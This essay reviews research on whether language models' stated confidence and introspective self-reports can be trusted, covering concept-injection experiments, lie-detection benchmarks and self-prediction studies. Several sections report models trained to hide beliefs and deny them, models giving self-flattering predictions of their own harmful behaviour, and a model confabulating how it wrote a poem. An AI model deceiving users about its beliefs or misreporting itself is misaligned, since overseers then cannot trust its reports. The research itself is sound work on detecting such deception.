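Beliefs also come in degrees. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three ways researchers measure a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They can ask for a percentage, ask 100 times who directed the film and count how often the model answers Fincher, or ask "True or false?" and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True". All three produce a number, but a model could produce sensible numbers by imitating how a careful person talks. Keeling and Street conclude that even if models have degrees of confidence, the figures researchers report may generally be wrong.

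One way to check such a figure is to see whether it predicts anything else. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game, and social science experiments with two possible results. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then tried to explain all the answers about a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief.

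Suppose the instructions are to test a patient if the chance of disease is above some threshold τ. In one version of their analysis, the probability that the model recommends the test is given by

logit P(test) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)], and α and β are the same for all cases. Take the invented values α = 0 and β = 2, with a threshold of one third. If z is 0.6, the odds of disease are 1.5, which is three times the threshold odds of 0.5. Squaring 3 gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of testing, or a probability of 0.9. If z is 0.2, the probability of testing is only 0.2. A larger β would mean that the model keeps more strictly to the threshold.

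For the most capable models, a value of z calculated from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and vice versa. The predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained good when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula in two of the areas and applied it to the third. Weaker models were much less predictable. The probability a capable model states is therefore usually a fair guide to what it will decide.

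On an interpretive account, this is close to what having a belief is, at least for decisions of this kind. On a representational account, more is required, because an observer calculated z from the answers and nobody has shown that anything in the model corresponds to it. The study also found that beliefs changed a good deal while a model was reasoning about a case. Asking a model for its judgement may therefore lead it to form one, and the answer may hold only for that conversation.

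### How much a report is worth

Whether a report is good evidence depends on how often the model would make it without the belief. In terms of odds,

odds of belief after the report = odds before × P(report | belief) / P(report | no belief).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Here are two cases with invented numbers.

| | Report made with the belief | Report made without it | Likelihood ratio | If belief was 50% likely before | If belief was 20% likely before |
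|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that nearly always makes the report | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 21% |
| Model whose reports depend on the belief | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% | 69% |

The model in the top row makes the right report more often when it has the belief, but its report is almost no evidence that it has the belief. The same sentence can belong in either row. "Cakes bake at 450°F" is weak evidence of belief if a prompt has instructed the model to say so, because the model would probably say it whether or not it believed it. The sentence is much stronger evidence if the model writes it in answer to a neutral question and could easily have given another figure.

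To put real numbers in the table, researchers need models that say the opposite of what they believe, and they need evidence of the belief other than what the model says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something. It found little evidence that most of these models held the hidden beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might just have learned to say it.

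Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentioned the belief that their answers denied. One treats every user as a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine "allée", but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it writes that it has no information. The translation is useful evidence because it shows the belief affecting a task that isn't about it. On new tasks like this, the better version acted on its assumption in 78 per cent of cases.

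They then tested four ways of detecting lies, measuring each by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt had told models to lie, two probes and a method based on answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained models, these three scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Only a judge that read the model's reasoning still did well, at 0.82, and it had an advantage because the team had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

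The advantage is hard to avoid, because researchers can test detectors only on lies that they can already identify in some other way. Cooney and colleagues think that current methods may still help as one check among several, but are far from supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal".

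## Injected concepts and whether a model can report its own states

A model can often report what it believes about Rome by thinking about Rome, because belief is transparent in this way. This doesn't work for "I am fairly sure that Rome is north of New York", because the model can't learn how strongly its internal states favour one answer from where the two cities are. A statement of confidence requires some access to those states, unless it is only a guess based on how hard the question looks. Statements about why a model gave an answer, or what it is currently representing, also require such access.

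A model can easily produce fluent statements of this kind without any access to its own states. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model replied that it had jotted down words, pictured a family of elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no way of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was most probably imitating similar accounts by human poets in its training text.

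A model's statement of confidence could be an imitation too, and nobody can tell by reading it. The statement is easier to check if researchers already know what state the model is in, and one way to know is to produce that state deliberately.

### Putting "bread" into a model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

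1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Do the same for many other words, and subtract their average from the activations for "bread". The remainder is a vector v that represents the concept of bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
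3. In an injection trial, add the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
4. In a clean trial, ask the same question and add nothing.

The addition in the third step is

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the model's normal activations and α is the strength of the injection. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0.3, 0.8, −0.1) and α is 2, the model continues its calculation from (2.6, 0.6, 0.3). The conversation never mentions bread, so the model can't find the answer by reading it.

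A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of injection trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so a "yes" was good evidence that a concept had been injected. A "no" was much weaker evidence against an injection. At these rates, if half the trials include an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of one only from 50 to 44 per cent.

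Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones dominated the reply. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injection but still mentioned the concept, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. But a model's ability to notice an injected concept depends a good deal on being told what to look for. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

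In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to the model. He made the word "bread" appear as the model's previous reply, where it made no sense, and the model said it was an accident. When he also injected the bread vector into the model's activations from before that reply, the model said the word was intentional. This was false, since Lindsey had put the word there. But the text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations.

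Lindsey says that a model shows introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, and would have been different if the state had been. This is not referential grounding. A model that has learned to call itself a transformer is accurate, but it may not have consulted anything about itself.
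- *Internality.* The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that reads back its reply, sees that it keeps mentioning bread and infers that something is wrong fails this test.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. If an injection only makes the word "love" more likely, a model may write "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything until the last word.

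The successful trials meet the first three criteria, but the fourth is harder to establish. An impulse to write "bread" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so Lindsey infers that something in the model represents the impulse as odd. He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence of such a representation.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models detected injections, but they often named the wrong concept. The most common wrong guess for both was "apple", which made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. The other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was.

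Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is. When a model names the right concept, the injection may only have made that word more likely. In a further test, they included the concept's name earlier in the conversation. This improved naming more than detection at every layer, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

Their other controls are a reason for caution. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen also answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because at the best layers Qwen answered yes to the original question more often than to any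 of the control questions.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found more evidence that a model can register the content of an injected concept. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through what its network had stored from that exchange. When they gave it a list of nine concepts, its internal probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.17. It nearly always recognized "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection can make a concept's name more probable without the model recognizing anything, and that this design doesn't clearly separate that effect from recognition.

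When asked directly, the model nearly always denied that a concept had been injected. The team also used a logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the final one. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. The final output became much more accurate when the prompt included a document about how a model might have access to its earlier states.

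| Study | Model | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20%, counting only correctly named concepts | 0 of 100 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 trials |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, question only | 0.3% | 0.2% |
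| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

The document doesn't help every model, and it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The best prompt for Qwen was a vague question combined with meaningless filler text, which is hard to explain if the model was learning from the document how to examine its own internal states.

### Why the usual answer is no

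Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to look for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 27B that produce these answers, and found two kinds. *Gates*, in the later layers, make the model more likely to answer "No" and are most active when nothing unusual is happening. *Evidence carriers*, concentrated in the layers soon after the injection, respond to particular kinds of change. For example, one carrier that responds to geological terms becomes active after an injection of "granite". Each of the hundreds of thousands of carriers has very little effect on the gates, but together they can suppress them enough for the model to answer "Yes".

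When the team reset the main gates to their values from a trial with no injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied gate values from injection trials into trials with no injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. The gates therefore help to cause the report. Detection rates also varied by concept, from 97 per cent for "trees" to zero for "monuments". Detection seems to fail when the carriers don't suppress the gates enough.

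The ability to detect an injected concept comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma answered yes in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. OLMo 3.1's developers published versions from each stage of training, and the model could distinguish trials with an injection from those without one only after the direct preference optimization stage.

Post-training also seems to suppress the ability. In a test with weaker injections, Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers suspect that developers train models to deny having thoughts, which leads the models to deny some things they could detect.

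A different task showed a similar split between detecting an injection and locating it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt, or at none, and asked three smaller models which word it was. On average the models found the right word in 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A small group of attention heads affected whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which word it chose. Macar and colleagues had found no single head that mattered much, but the tasks are too different for the two results to conflict. Zou and colleagues used only the concepts that had been easiest to locate in earlier tests, and their models still reported an injection in 11 to 37 per cent of trials without one.

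### An altered state or just an odd one?

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations have been altered" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they often reported an injection in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given the option to answer that the prompt had been manipulated.

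This is strong evidence that these models don't detect injections as such, but weaker evidence that they detect nothing about themselves. Telling a model that it is obsessed with bread also changes its activations, so both kinds of trial may put it into an unusual state. Someone can know that she feels sick without knowing whether the cause is a virus or something she ate. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from.

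Singh and colleagues also ask for more than a correct answer. They reserve "introspection" for systems with second-order representations, which are states about the system's other states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. It would detect many injections, but it wouldn't represent its own states any more than a smoke alarm does. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change does count as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Macar's circuit is more complicated than a single threshold, but a system could have all the same gates and carriers without representing any of its states as its own.

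### Temperature and the thermometer

A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The network gives each possible token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 98 per cent if T is 0.5, 88 per cent if T is 1 and 73 per cent if T is 2. The software applies T after the network has finished calculating, so the network can learn about the setting only from the tokens already chosen.

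Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In one of their examples, a model writes a sentence about elephants and then judges from it whether its temperature is high or low. They accept a correct judgment as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the report. They reject a model's account of how it wrote a poem, because such a causal link is unlikely.

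Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too generous. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she reads it and says that she has a fever, her report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but she hasn't introspected. Song and colleagues require *privileged access*, which means that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) adopts a similar requirement and gives the example of hunger. A hungry person usually feels her hunger, while everyone else has to work it out from what she says and does.

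In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google each wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures between 0 and 2, then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. If crazy and factual sentences each come equally often from high and low settings, a model that judges this way will be right half the time.

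In a second study, models also judged the temperature at which other models had generated sentences. They were no more accurate than chance, and no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. This is a problem for Comșa and Shanahan too, because their definition requires accuracy. A model may occasionally meet it, but the elephant sentence is a poor example of something models can do reliably.

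The table shows how each definition applies to the three main cases.

| | Account of writing a poem | Temperature judged from a sentence | Injected concept detected before the model mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | No | Yes, if accurate | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | No | No, because outsiders can do the same | Yes, if outsiders have no equally cheap and reliable method |
| Lindsey | No | No, because the information passes through the output | Probably, though he has only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion |
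| Singh and colleagues | No | No | Not established |

Song's definition has the odd consequence that a model would stop introspecting if someone invented a perfect probe for its states that needed little compute, even though nothing in the model had changed. Privileged access is better understood as a test of whether asking the model is worthwhile. A user gains little from a model's self-report if another model could give the same answer after reading the same text.

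### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues reported that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This looked like privileged access, although the ability came from fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this by simulating its own answer. For example, if it were asked whether its reply to a question would start with a vowel, it could work out the reply and check the first letter, while a different model would have to guess. This uses the model's own network but doesn't require the model to represent anything about that network.

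Other results have been less encouraging. Lederman and Mahowald mention an earlier study by Song and others in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations to test whether models can predict their own behaviour. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in school and university subjects when a user objects. Others measured lying under pressure, demographic bias and rule-breaking. The models came from six developers and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

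For each evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar checked whether predictions rose and fell with the model's actual behaviour across situations. The table shows the average correlations.

| What the predictor saw | Model asked about itself | Same model asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
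| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. In a further test, models that read records of their own earlier behaviour scored 0.19, while another model that read the same records scored 0.28. The frontier models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at recognizing which tendencies were their own.

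If all models behave alike, a model has little distinctive to know about itself. Models behaved nearly alike on the capability evaluation, where they mostly found the same subjects hard, but they differed a great deal on two sets of tasks about following rules as an agent. On those tasks, with the exact questions available, models predicted their own behavior (0.11 and 0.22) better than they predicted that of AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about equally well (0.24 and 0.21), so even this difference isn't a sign of self-knowledge.

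The one consistent effect of naming the model as the subject was a more flattering answer. Models put the rate of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general.

These are predictions about what a model would do, not reports of its current state. People can know that they feel calm and still be wrong about how they would behave in a fire. The study is therefore better evidence about how far to trust a model that says "I would never do that" than about whether a model can notice an injected concept.

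*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a more favourable case. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of invented characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as noise and price. The training showed the model only which choices were right, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model what the weights were. The table gives two correlations at two points in the training.

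| Training step | Model's choices compared with the character's true weights | Model's stated weights compared with its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000 the model could make the choices but not yet describe them well. At step 3,000 it could do both, although nobody had trained it to describe anything. The weights were random, so the model couldn't have succeeded by relying on common sense.

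Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, with one model in each pair accurate about its choices and the other not, and measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two patterns of components was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others, where 1 means the patterns are the same. This suggests that an accurate report draws on some of the same stored preferences as the choice. The method could be useful where nobody can check the report itself, but so far it works for one narrow kind of preference that researchers put into the models. When the team trained all the layers of smaller Qwen models, the models learned to choose about as well but not to describe their choices. One with 14 billion parameters described its choices much more accurately when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

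### What a rating from 0 to 9 measures

Researchers often ask a model to rate its confidence or mood with a number. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for four states: how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model was. They used eight models with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, and 100 conversations of ten turns with each. After every turn they asked for a rating, without leaving the question in the conversation. They calculated the rating as

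r = Σ d × P(d),

where d is each digit from 0 to 9 and P(d) is the probability that the model gives it. If a model is equally likely to answer 6 or 8, for example, its rating is 7.

Martorell and Bianchi compared the probe's reading during the reply before the question with its reading just as the model began to answer. In cases where a rating and a probe were clearly related, the earlier reading explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the later one explained 13.6 per cent. The question had changed the reading, typically by about three standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply changed it by the same amount. So a rating of happiness mostly tracks a state that the model enters after the question, while the person asking usually wants to know about the state before it.

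When the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so a causal link exists by Comșa and Shanahan's standard. But the rating was more closely related to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and larger models did no better. Someone who read the rating as a measure of happiness would therefore often be measuring something else.

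All this assumes that the probes measure the states they are named after, which is in real doubt for truth probes. Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes by, for example, telling models to reply as happily as possible, and the readings rose as expected. They didn't study confidence, so their results show how a report like "I am 80 per cent sure" could be wrong, but not that such reports are wrong.

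### People also invent reasons

Human self-reports aren't a perfect standard either. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned the position. Psychologists call this confabulation, which differs from lying because the person believes the explanation.

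Lederman and Mahowald read Nisbett and Wilson as showing that people can have a real signal that something unusual has happened and fill in the rest with whatever seems plausible. They see a resemblance to models that correctly notice an injection and then say "apple". The elephant poem is more like Nisbett and Wilson's stockings experiment, since in both cases the explanation is what one would expect from anyone in that position.

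People can be wrong about the reasons for their choices and still be right about other things. The shoppers, for example, knew which pair they had chosen. Similarly, a model might misdescribe how it wrote a poem but report its confidence accurately, or correctly report an injected concept but give false reasons for what it did, so each kind of report needs to be tested separately.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* translate a model's activations directly into English, which might avoid the need for self-reports. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the man by the window" may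 pick out the right guest at a party even if the guest is a woman with short hair. The descriptions therefore need checking much as a model's self-reports do, for example by changing the activation and seeing whether the model behaves as the description predicts.

### From an injected concept to "I am fairly sure"

Concept injection experiments refute the claim that everything a model says about itself is imitation of human writing. No text in the conversation indicates that a concept has been injected, yet some models say they detect one in many of the injection trials and almost never in trials without an injection. Their internal states must therefore have some influence on their reports.

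Detecting an injected concept is very different from making an ordinary statement of confidence. An injection is a large, artificial disturbance, and the circuit that Macar and colleagues found responds to departures from normal. When a model answers an everyday question about Rome, there may be no departure to detect. "I am fairly sure" also has to convey how confident the model is, and researchers dispute the evidence that models can identify the content of a state rather than just detect that it is unusual. Even a yes-or-no report of an injection depends on the wording of the prompt and on how developers trained the model to talk about itself.

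A phrase like "I am fairly sure" can be useful even if the model isn't introspecting. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and adds the phrase to 100 of its answers. It gets 80 of those right, but only 50 of the others. A user should trust the answers with the phrase more. But if a second model sees only the questions and picks out the same 100 as easy, the phrase may reflect only how difficult the questions are, rather than anything specific to the first model.

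To find out whether it reflects more, researchers could keep the question the same and change the model's state. If they weakened whatever makes the model favour "north" over "south", an introspective report should change from "fairly sure" to "not sure" even if the answer stays the same. They would also need to measure how often the model says "fairly sure" when the corresponding state is absent, because the likelihood ratio depends on that rate. Lindsey's 100 clean trials provide the rate for "I detect an injected thought", but not for "fairly sure".

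For everyday purposes, Smolin and Wilder's results are better support for a model's stated confidence, because capable models usually made decisions consistent with the probabilities they gave. This consistency is evidence about how a model will act on a question, and it would be equally strong evidence if the model had no access to its own states.
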